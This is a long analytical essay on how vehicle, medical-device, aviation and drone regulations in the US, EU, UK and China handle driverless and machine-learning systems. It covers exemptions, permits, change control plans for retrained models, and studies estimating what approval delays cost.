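A company would not need an exemption if the standards no longer assumed a human driver. NHTSA proposed several such changes in 2026. In March it proposed that cars without manual controls should not have to display the gear position to a driver or meet windscreen defrosting and wiping requirements. In April it proposed changing the rule that places a tyre label on the "driver's side", because a car without a driver has no such side.

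The brake proposal followed in June. A car without manual controls would need no brake pedal, but it would have to stop within the same distance as before. The test would measure that distance from when the computer sends the braking command, rather than from when a foot presses the pedal. The parking brake would still have to hold the car on a 20% slope for five minutes. Crowell & Moring say the proposal changes how a manufacturer can comply without relaxing the required performance. That seems right for the brakes, but these tests would not check whether the car brakes for the right things.

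In October NHTSA turned to the rules for vehicle lights. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports that a car operated only by software would no longer need manual turn signal controls. Manufacturers could also fit cyan lamps to show other people that a car was driving itself. One member of the public objected that drivers might take advantage of a cautious car, for instance by cutting in front of it. The lamps would be optional, so a company with this concern could leave them off.

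Zoox would still need an exemption after these changes. Its exemption covers eight standards. By the autumn NHTSA had published proposals on four, for defrosting, wiping, lights and brakes, and had announced plans to revise three more, on rear visibility and protecting people inside the car. The eighth, on window glass, was not on NHTSA's July list of planned changes. The proposals also have no legal effect until NHTSA adopts final rules.

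Congress could move faster. Covington describes the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill that would let developers remove manual controls and would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated driving. Another bill would give NHTSA one year to decide on each exemption request. Under that deadline, GM would have had a decision on the Origin by 2023, though a regulator that lacks evidence can meet the deadline by refusing the request.

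NHTSA has abandoned an attempt to supervise driverless cars more broadly. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP. Companies that shared safety information and submitted to independent assessment could have received exemptions from vehicle standards. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. Companies had said that the burden of reporting would outweigh the benefits, and the agency expected few to take part.

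The programme had little to offer a company like Waymo, which could already deploy its cars without an exemption. Safety groups saw the same weakness and wanted participation to be mandatory. A mandatory programme would also have covered cars with steering wheels, matching supervision more closely to risk. But it would have created a federal hurdle for companies that had so far avoided one.

### The warning triangles

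Trucks are a partial exception to the division between federal and state control because the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates how companies operate them across state lines. One of its rules required a driver to get out of the truck.

When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for any reason other than ordinary traffic, the driver has 10 minutes to put out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles. On an ordinary road, one goes about 10 feet from the truck on the side facing traffic, and one goes about 100 feet away in each direction. A driverless truck may detect a fault, pull over safely and call for help, but it can't put out triangles.

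Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, asked in 2023 to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) reports that the agency refused in December 2024 because the request "lacks necessary monitoring controls to ensure highway safety". Aurora sued, then dropped the lawsuit in 2025 after the agency, now under the Trump administration, gave it a temporary waiver.

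The waivers were short. One granted in January 2026 ran to 9 April, and the agency extended it to 9 July, according to Covington. It also covered other operators that asked for the same treatment. In April the agency sought comments on a five-year exemption. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) notes that the request involved three regulations, one of which generally requires a truck's lamps to burn steadily. Operators therefore needed permission both to use a flashing beacon and to replace the triangles with it.

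The agency granted the five-year exemption, effective 7 October 2026. It applies to any company whose trucks can drive without human help under defined conditions (Level 4 automation).

While Aurora waited for a waiver, its trucks could still drive themselves and gather data with a person in the cab to put out triangles. In spring 2025, still without a waiver, it also began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody aboard. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, which was concerned about prototype parts in the truck. The triangle rule was therefore not the immediate cause.

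The rule would have mattered more as the fleet grew. A company might arrange for someone to reach one stopped truck within 10 minutes on a single route, if the agency accepted that the person didn't have to be the driver. Doing the same for hundreds of trucks across Texas would require staff waiting along every highway, which would use up much of the savings on drivers. The waivers removed this problem for only a few months at a time, so it was risky to order trucks that would be in use for years. Aurora had 109 driverless trucks when it asked for the five-year exemption, and Land Line reports that the exemption could help it expand to thousands.

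The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, objected that beacons might fail with the truck's power or be hidden if the truck lay on its side. It also said Aurora's research didn't cover enough curves, hills, weather conditions and types of failure. The agency replied that people knock triangles over, misplace them, or cannot put them out after a crash, and that it had no data suggesting beacons fail more often.

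That reply is weaker than it looks, because a lack of data showing that beacons fail more often doesn't show that they don't, and a company that wants to drop a safety requirement should normally supply the evidence. In 2024 the agency counted the lack of monitoring against Aurora, but in 2026 it counted the lack of evidence partly against the objectors. Beacons do have the advantage that they can start flashing at once, while a driver may take up to 10 minutes to set out warning devices, and nobody has to walk along a highway to place them. A trial comparing how approaching drivers respond to beacons and to the standard devices would have been fairly cheap and could have settled much of the dispute before 2024.

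Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight in a van, is challenging the earlier waivers in a federal appeals court. In September 2026 he asked the court to halt them, arguing that they put him in danger from stopped trucks. On 5 October the court refused to suspend them while it considers the case, and that same day he asked it to reconsider.

### California's permits and the suspension of Cruise

A car that meets every federal standard may still need state permission to drive itself. In California, a company needs permission from two agencies to run a driverless taxi service. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the car may drive itself on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

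| Stage | Agency | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Drive with a trained person ready to take over |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Drive with nobody at the wheel, while staff monitor the cars remotely |
| Deployment | DMV | Offer the cars for public use outside testing |
| Passenger pilot | Utilities Commission | Carry the public without charging fares |
| Passenger deployment | Utilities Commission | Charge fares |

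The commission issues separate permits for service with a safety driver and without one. To charge for driverless rides, a company needs the commission's driverless deployment permit and a deployment permit from the DMV. The DMV requires deployed vehicles to meet federal standards or have an exemption, so a delay at NHTSA could also hold up a company's state application. InsideEVs reported that Zoox still needed permits from both state agencies to charge fares in San Francisco after NHTSA granted it an exemption.

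Cruise went through these stages over several years. In October 2020 the DMV allowed it to test cars with no one aboard in San Francisco, the first such permit for the city's streets, as Just Auto reported. In June 2022 the commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides in part of the city, mostly at night. On 10 August 2023 the commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, despite objections from city officials.

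On 2 October 2023 another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured. On 24 October California's DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test in the state with a safety driver. The company soon halted driverless operations in every state. It later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a criminal fine of $500,000, according to Reuters (2025). In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi business.

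Cruise had passed every stage of California's process and still hurt someone, which opponents could cite as an argument against pre-deployment rules. But no practical set of tests could cover every sequence of events, and this one began with another driver's mistake. The permits did let the state remove Cruise's cars within about three weeks, without waiting for a court or a recall. The state could also act against only the company whose conduct had caused concern, so Waymo kept its permits and continued to operate.

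The episode also showed how much the DMV depended on the company it supervised, since only Cruise had the full video and sensor records from the car. Requiring a company to report incidents helps only if the agency can check the reports, so NHTSA's condition that Zoox provide video is probably more useful than another stage of approval would be.

California's original permit rules for autonomous vehicles excluded heavy trucks because they barred any vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds, regardless of how well it drove. In April 2025, the state's DMV proposed to allow them. Aurora had begun operating in Texas, which had no such exclusion.

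### Approval in other countries

Under a 2022 EU regulation, authorities examine the manufacturer's safety case, audit how it manages safety, and test the vehicle on tracks and roads before they approve a driverless vehicle's automated driving system. The manufacturer must then monitor the system and report serious problems. The regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing this through testing alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, so authorities must also rely on other evidence.

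The regulation covers vehicles built without a driver's position, so a design like Zoox's has a route to approval in Europe. But as adopted in 2022, it applied only to small production runs, which for passenger cars means 1,500 of each type a year across the EU. This limit is lower than the American cap, and it also applies to cars with steering wheels. The Commission has said it wants to widen the rules. Member states also keep control over where the vehicles drive. Germany, for example, requires a permit for the vehicle, approval of its operating area, and remote supervision by a person.

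The Dutch approval of Tesla's FSD covers only driver assistance. A company that wants to remove the driver has to seek approval under different rules, which require much more evidence.

Two United Nations agreements link many countries' vehicle rules. Under the 1958 agreement, countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation recognise each other's approvals under it. The EU, Japan and the United Kingdom take part, but the United States does not. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, produces global technical regulations that each country must put into its own law.

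On 24 June 2026, after five years of work, the UN's vehicle forum approved a global technical regulation for automated driving. It also amended about 90 other regulations to address how they apply to driverless vehicles, according to Covington. The number of amendments suggests that Europe had much the same problem with pedals and mirrors as the United States. The American delegation supported the new regulation, but it will have no force in the United States unless NHTSA writes its own rule. If NHTSA adopted most of it, Waymo would face a federal test of its driving for the first time.

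The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in 2024 for England, Wales and Scotland, requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle is ready to take control, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. This makes responsibility clearer than in the United States, where it can depend on the state.

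Most of the Act's system is not yet in force. The government aims to have the full system working in the second half of 2027 and planned to start issuing permits for driverless passenger services from spring 2026. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. British companies can already test with a safety driver who follows the ordinary traffic laws, so the wait affects commercial service more than development, as in America.

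China has relied heavily on permits from city governments. A company typically starts with a safety driver on selected roads. It then applies to move that person to the passenger seat, then to supervise the cars remotely, and finally to charge fares. Cities including Wuhan, Shenzhen and Beijing have allowed taxi services this way, in areas that local authorities choose. As in California, a company can use evidence from one stage to apply for the next.

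China's national government has moved more slowly on privately owned cars. In December 2025 the industry ministry gave its first approvals to two models that can drive themselves while the driver looks away but stays ready to take over. Changan's model was approved only for congested traffic in Chongqing at up to 50 kilometres per hour, and the model from BAIC's Arcfox brand for selected roads in Beijing at up to 80 kilometres per hour. A robotaxi company may therefore be allowed to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel in a city where a private owner still has to be ready to drive.

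## Can a machine keep learning after it is approved?

An authority approves the version of a machine that it has examined. But developers improve machine learning by retraining it, and each retraining produces a different version. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes this conflict for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. The FDA generally requires another submission if the manufacturer later needs to change the device.

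The size of the problem depends on how the machine learns. A frozen model keeps the same parameters after training. Its developer can retrain it on new data, test it and send it out as an update, but each release is also frozen, so an assessor has a fixed version to examine. A continually learning model adjusts its own parameters while in use. Two robots shipped with the same person detector could respond differently to the same worker a month later, and neither would match the version the assessor tested.

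Regulated products rarely learn continually. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for governing medical AI after sale, manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation. By June 2026 the FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning.

A frozen model can still become less accurate when its input data change, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner. Manufacturers don't have to report this kind of gradual decline, so the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture it. Slow approval of updates can therefore keep a deteriorating model in use.

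### How old does a model get while it waits?

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every month and each review takes four months. When the authority approves a model, the developer already has four newer ones.

If the company can submit every model as soon as it is ready, it gets an approval each month, and the deployed model is always between four and five months old. If the authority handles only one submission at a time, the company submits its latest model on the day of each approval, so only one in four models is ever reviewed. The deployed model is four months old when it enters service and eight months old when it is replaced, or six months on average.

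If only one model can be reviewed at a time, and a new one is ready whenever a review ends, the average age of the model in use is 1.5 times the length of the review. Developing models faster doesn't reduce it. If reviews can overlap, the average age is the length of the review plus half the time between releases.

How far an older model falls behind the newest depends on how quickly the models improve. If each month's model makes 3% fewer errors than the last, a six-month-old model makes about 20% more errors than the newest. If the monthly improvement is 0.5%, the difference is only about 3%. If the delay is constant, deployed models improve as fast as new ones, only later, unless the developer needs experience with one version to train the next.

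### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes when it applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another application. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it an explicit legal basis in 2022. The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025.

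The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers the main routes to the American market: 510(k) clearance for devices similar to one already on sale, De Novo classification for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices.

The manufacturer begins the plan by listing the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model on images from another make of scanner. Next it writes a protocol for each change, which sets out how it will gather data, retrain and test the model, and what results the new version must achieve. Finally it assesses the impact of the changes, including their risks, and explains how it will control those risks.

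To update the device later, the manufacturer checks that the change is on the list and follows the protocol. If the new version fails the test, the old one stays in use. The FDA's guidance also covers labelling and explains which changes still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

Under a plan, the FDA judges the procedure for producing and testing a model before the model exists, so the plan depends on a good test. If the test patients include few children, for example, an update could make the model worse at diagnosing children and still pass.

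### An update to a lung-scan reader

Fibresolve is software that reads chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish it from more than 200 other lung diseases, and if the scan is inconclusive, they may have to remove a piece of lung to examine. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a change control plan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the software's maker, IMVARIA, describe how the developers used the plan to produce a second version.

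The first version used only the scan. For the second, the developers added another neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air the patient can forcefully breathe out). The software combines the outputs of the old and new networks, or uses the old network alone if the patient has no breathing measurement.

The developers had to show that the new version identified more than 30% of patients with the disease and cleared more than 80% of those without it. They also had to show that it was less than 10 percentage points worse than the old version on each measure. They set this margin in the protocol, then tested both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had been in the training data.

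| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified, of 83 patients with the disease | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Cleared, of 217 patients without it | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The second version passed because even the lower ends of the two intervals, −1.2 and −0.5, are well above −10. It may be no better than the first, since a net gain of three patients in each group could easily be due to chance. Both versions found only 11.8% of the patients who had the disease but whose lungs still worked well, so the extra information didn't help with the cases that are hardest to see on a scan.

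The plan let IMVARIA add a new kind of network and new inputs, which is a bigger change than retraining on more scans. But a 10-point margin is generous. If a company compared each update only with the one before, small losses in performance could add up to a large one. IMVARIA avoided this by comparing the update with the version the FDA had originally authorised.

Reusing the same 300 patients is a further weakness. It matters little for one update, but developers who see the results of many updates tested on the same patients gradually learn what passes, even if they never train on the scans. A company that wanted to release a model every month would need a steady supply of new test patients. Such patients are hard to find for this disease because a reliable diagnosis often requires surgery, and about 95% of the 300 had had lung tissue removed. A change control plan can remove the wait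 for a reviewer, but for some devices collecting good test data could take longer than the review did.

### What the plans leave out, and how many companies use them

A plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. IMVARIA, for example, could not use its plan to make Fibresolve detect lung cancer. In principle a plan can include updates that software makes automatically, but they must stay within limits and pass tests that the FDA has already accepted, so a device is not free to learn whatever it can from its patients.

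*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan. Only 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that there "remain unidentified barriers".

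*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share of devices with a plan for 2024 alone, 28 of 168, or 16.7%. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because if both include every plan, the FDA authorised only 15 devices with plans in 2023 and 2025 combined. The researchers probably selected devices differently. On either count, at least five devices in six had no plan.

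Some manufacturers may not intend to retrain their models. Others may find it hard to commit to changes years ahead, because a developer who doesn't know which kind of network will work best in two years can't include it in a plan. Low use of the plans therefore doesn't show that the FDA is refusing them, but most AI devices still depend on the older system, which requires new submissions for significant changes.

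### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance don't count as substantial, an exception that resembles an FDA plan.

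*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of future changes must be, and that EU medical-device law has no directly equivalent concept. A manufacturer may therefore have to check under both laws whether an update needs approval, and the answers may differ.

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 gave manufacturers another reason to leave old models unchanged. The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, but the amended Act exempts systems already on the market by then until their design changes significantly. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling identical ones without a new certificate. If it retrains the model in September 2028 to correct a weakness, it may have to meet all the new requirements, while a competitor that leaves a similar weakness uncorrected does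 not. The amended Act leaves open whether new parameters alone count as a significant design change. If regulators decided that they do not, this incentive would be weaker.

The Omnibus also lists the types of AI that outside assessors can apply to assess, including "AI systems that learn from their environment". The EU evidently expects companies to submit such systems, although the list includes no method for assessing them.

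Under the Machinery Regulation's own definition, a substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. Whoever makes the change takes on the manufacturer's duties. A warehouse owner who retrained a robot's person detector on local video could become the robot's legal manufacturer if the robot then needed an extra guard. Updates planned by the original manufacturer fall outside the definition, but a detector that keeps learning in the warehouse is a self-evolving safety component, so it needs outside assessment from the start.

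### Updates to vehicles

UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU and many other countries apply, covers software updates to vehicles. The manufacturer must first show an approval authority that it manages updates properly. It must know which software each car contains, work out whether an update affects an approved system, protect the update from tampering, and keep the car safe if the installation fails. The manufacturer's certificate lasts three years.

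If an update doesn't affect anything the type approval covers, as with a change to the music player, the manufacturer can send it out without asking the authority. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority before releasing it, as Tesla did with its lower speed margin. The UN rule therefore speeds up harmless updates but doesn't let an authority approve a future driving model in advance, the way an FDA plan might. American carmakers certify their own products, so they can usually send out a new driving model without approval.

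### Aircraft

Aviation authorities are stricter. Manufacturers usually show that aircraft software is acceptable by following DO-178C, a standard that sets requirements according to the harm a failure could cause. It sets 71 objectives for Level A software, whose failure could cause a crash with many deaths, and 26 for Level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects.

Level A requires full traceability between requirements and code, which a neural network lacks. Engineers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If the software applies the brakes when the wheels are on the ground, the speed is above 60 knots and the pilot has not touched the pedals, showing this for all three conditions takes at least four tests. A neural network contains hardly any such decisions, so engineers would learn as little about it from these tests as they do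 from testing every branch.

Testing the whole aircraft for long enough isn't practical either. For large airliners, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to fly that long, and each retraining would restart the test.

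Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. It began with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, an analysis of why engineers cannot reliably apply existing standards to AI. The committee is now writing a standard for developing aircraft systems with machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

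The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing its own requirements. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into levels by its relationship with the human user. Level 0 only gathers and analyses information, Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 can act under human oversight, and Level 3 may operate with little or no human intervention. EASA expects near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic".

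In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it said respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build these specifications into the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft concept paper that extends its technical guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, with comments due by 12 August. The paper is guidance, so it doesn't give manufacturers a settled way to certify a learned flight controller.

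The Omnibus changed aviation law less than machinery law. The Commission has to take the AI Act's technical requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components, but the Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to aircraft. The Omnibus extended the Commission's obligation to seven more articles of the aviation law, a change the EU called a "technical correction". The Omnibus left the existing authorities and certification procedures in place.

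In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguished "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Conventional certification can at least begin with learned AI, because the version being assessed stays the same. The FAA favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses.

This caution has a drawback, since EASA acknowledges that some AI could improve safety in ways that conventional methods can't. But EASA's approach allows some learning outside the critical systems. If a person or another system independently checks everything an AI tool produces, the tool may not need approval. An airline could then retrain a model that suggests which parts to inspect, provided an engineer checks its output and doesn't skip inspections when the model predicts no problem.

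### Drones beyond the operator's sight

Small drones can kill far fewer people than an airliner, and regulators treat their autonomy more leniently, but the rules still often assume that a person is watching. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that under current American rules, most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly beyond the operator's sight. In November 2026, the FAA authorised the company Skyways to fly an autonomous aircraft from Louisiana to a Shell platform in the Gulf. RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026) reports that the flight would include a pipeline inspection and a simulated delivery.

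The EU excludes autonomous drone flights, in which the remote pilot can't intervene, from its least regulated category. To fly this way, an operator generally needs permission, which depends on the operation's risks, including who might be underneath.

The FAA has proposed a rule, Part 108, that would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Staff would supervise largely automated drones without having to steer them. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet FAA-accepted standards instead of getting the full certification required for airliners. On 3 December, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version was still under federal review. If the FAA keeps this approach, a manufacturer that retrains its navigation software will presumably have to check that its declaration is still true, which should take less time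 than certifying the drone again.

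## How much delay do the rules cause, and what does it cost or save?

A rule delays deployment only when it is the last obstacle. An approval process can take years without delaying anything if the machine would not have been ready sooner, so the length of a review is a poor measure of the delay it causes.

### The last obstacle

Suppose a machine needs 36 months of engineering and 30 months of approval. If the company can do both at once, it can start selling after 36 months, and the rule adds nothing. If the authority will examine only a finished machine, approval runs from month 36 to month 66, and the rule adds 30 months. Most cases fall somewhere in between. If approval can start in month s, then

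delay = max(0, s + 30 − 36) months.

Applying in month 6 adds no delay, while applying in month 20 adds 14 months. Developers of machines with learned components tend to apply later, because they like to keep retraining until the end and an assessor needs a fixed version to test.

How much delay the rules cause also depends on other obstacles. If the company's factory doesn't open until month 60, an approval that arrives in month 66 adds only 6 months of delay. If the machine costs more than the labour it replaces, faster approval won't help.

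The formula leaves out machines that are never submitted for approval. A company that expects a 30-month wait may drop the project or never start it, and records of approval times won't include that decision.

Outsiders rarely know when the engineering was finished, but they can look at what happened once a rule stopped applying. Zoox started charging for rides in Las Vegas ten days after its federal exemption took effect, so needing the exemption was probably the last obstacle to charging fares there. Aurora put observers back in its trucks in 2025 because the trucks' manufacturer asked it to, so the warning-triangle rule was not the last obstacle then.

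### What happened with medical devices

Some of the best causal evidence comes from medical devices, because the FDA keeps dated records and the requirements differ between devices and between countries.

Ariel Stern, in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), compared the first high-risk medical device of each type with those that followed. The first devices spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process. She estimated that a delay this long costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Earlier research on drugs had found the opposite, a small advantage for the first of each type.

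The dissertation version of the study covers 847 devices in 249 product categories, with applications from 1977 to 2007. Stern found little evidence that unfamiliar technology explains the longer wait. The FDA sometimes creates a new category for a modified device whose technology it already knows, as it did for heart defibrillators with two electrodes instead of one. The first device in such a category still tended to wait longer.

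Written guidance made more difference. The FDA received its first application for a drug-coated stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, in 2002. It published its criteria for judging these stents in 2008, after receiving applications for five of them. Across this and eight similar cases, approval times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, once the criteria were public.

This finding probably carries over to learned controllers. Makers of humanoid robots are waiting for a standard on safe stopping, much as stent makers waited for guidance, and a regulator could shorten the wait by publishing its requirements, without loosening them. The size of the effect is less certain. The FDA had reviewed several similar devices by the time it published each set of criteria, so experience may explain part of the fall. Stern also could not observe devices that companies abandoned before approval.

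Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happens when the requirements themselves become lighter. The FDA sorts devices into three classes: manufacturers of Class III devices generally need clinical evidence and full premarket approval, manufacturers of Class II devices usually have to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and most manufacturers of Class I devices just register their facilities. Rogers looked at 12 types of device, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. He measured how each type changed after the move and subtracted the change in similar types that had not moved.

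Patent filings and new device submissions rose by between 140% and 337%, depending on the comparison group. The increases were from a small base, an average of eight patents and one submission a year for each device type. Patents rose gradually, as one would expect if companies were starting new research, while submissions jumped as soon as the lighter rules took effect. Rogers suggests that some companies had held back finished products because of the cost of approval, and that others brought over devices already on sale in Europe. For those products, the old requirements seem to have been the last obstacle.

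The safety results are harder to interpret. Rogers found no consistent change in serious adverse events after the moves to Class II, though his preferred comparison suggests a rise in hospitalisations. Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution called the adverse-event results in an earlier version "somewhat noisy" in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*.

When the FDA moved lower-risk devices from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71%. Rogers attributes this to liability, because companies could no longer defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with the FDA's requirements. The largest companies, which had the most to lose in court, improved safety the most. When more devices were moved in 2015, after companies had already lost this defence, their safety did not change.

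These results only weakly support relaxing the rules on learned controllers now. The FDA relaxed the rules for established devices whose risks it understood. Rogers estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II increases the danger unless that type has existed for at least about 30 years, and that moving it from Class II to Class I does so unless it has existed for at least about 63. Both estimates are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered data. But neural networks that steer vehicles or balance robots among the public have been in use for far less than 30 years.

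Neither study compares the harm from a delay with the value of what regulators learn during it. Grennan and Town (2015) tried to do this in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, for coronary stents sold between 2004 and 2013. The EU required evidence that a stent was safe, while the FDA also required evidence that it worked, which often meant a large clinical trial. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe 10 months earlier. The gap can't be due to unfinished engineering, because the companies were already selling the same product in Europe.

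American doctors also had fewer stents to choose from, an average of 11 compared with 39 in Europe. About 81% of the European products never reached the United States, but those products made up only 23% of the stents that European doctors used.

The extra American testing was useful to Europeans too. While a stent was in American trials, its use in Europe grew and became steadier, which suggests that doctors were learning from the results. Stents outside the trials showed neither pattern. Grennan and Town used a model to weigh the value of this information against the losses from delay and reduced choice. They found no statistically significant difference between the American policy and the best one, and estimated that longer trials would have raised the total benefit from stents in Europe by 5% to 8%.

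They also found that European hospitals learned practically nothing from ordinary use of stents, because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome. If ordinary use had been as informative as a trial, at no extra cost, regulators could have required less testing in advance and raised the benefit by up to 19%.

A driverless car records nearly everything it does, so its early use could be far more informative than a stent's, provided that the company has to share the records. But a delay is worth much less if it doesn't produce good evidence, and most learned controllers have no test comparable to a stent trial, which measures how patients fare.

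Delay can also discourage investment by using up a product's patent protection, which runs from the filing date. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of European device policy, describes a model in which three extra years of protection for Class III devices would raise development effort for the EU market by about 13%, though this figure depends on the model's assumptions. Until 2026, the evidence that delays under the EU's newer device law reduce innovation came largely from companies' own reports.

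### Mines, highways and farms

Nobody has run a study like these on learned controllers, but some similar machines work under different rules. Komatsu, a Japanese heavy equipment maker, put driverless haul trucks into commercial service at a Chilean copper mine in 2008. Seventeen years later, in 2025, Aurora first hauled freight on a Texas highway with nobody aboard.

Mines still have safety regulators, but trucks that stay inside a mine don't need permission to use public roads. Road rules don't explain the whole 17 years, though, because the mine was also a much easier place to drive. The owner could keep pedestrians out, map every route and fit the other vehicles with tracking equipment. The early trucks relied mainly on satellite positioning, radar and programmed routes, so they didn't need a neural network to predict what a cyclist would do.

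Mines also had a stronger financial reason to automate. A haul truck costs millions of dollars and works day and night, often in a remote place where drivers are expensive. The savings from replacing its drivers could cover the price of costly sensors long before the same equipment was worth buying for an ordinary truck.

Road rules probably account for only a small part of the 17 years, and the difficulty and cost of the technology for most of it. Texas has expressly allowed vehicles to drive with nobody aboard since 2017 and required no special permit until its 2025 law, yet driverless freight took eight years to begin there. Aurora's conventional trucks already had the controls that federal standards require, and the triangle rule would have been manageable on a single route.

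California's exclusion of heavy driverless trucks probably had little direct effect before Aurora started in Texas, because no company was offering such a service anywhere. The exclusion was still in place when Aurora started, and its effect may have grown since. Investors might also have spent more, and earlier, if they had expected California's highways to open. The comparison with Texas can't rule this out, because the same companies and investors were looking at both states.

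Comparing California with other states suggests that its operator rule is not the main obstacle to driverless tractors. The rule keeps them away from farm workers, and federal workplace rules contain no equivalent. John Deere announced a driverless tractor for tilling large fields in January 2022, but such machines still seem to be uncommon in other states. Monarch could sell its tractor outside California, and Californian farmers could use it with a driver, yet the company laid off its workforce.

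This suggests that price and reliability held driverless tractors back more than the rule did, but the comparison may understate the rule's effect on Monarch. Its small electric tractor suited vineyards, and California grows most of the country's wine grapes. A company shut out of its best market may never sell enough to bring down its costs, and so fail in other states too. A better test would compare vineyards of similar size in California and in a state without the rule. If driverless tractors were rare in both, that would be strong evidence that the rule was not the main obstacle.

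### Lives lost by waiting

Delaying driverless cars may lead to more deaths if the cars are safer than the people they replace. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how many more in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. They compared a policy of allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with one of waiting until they are nearly perfect.

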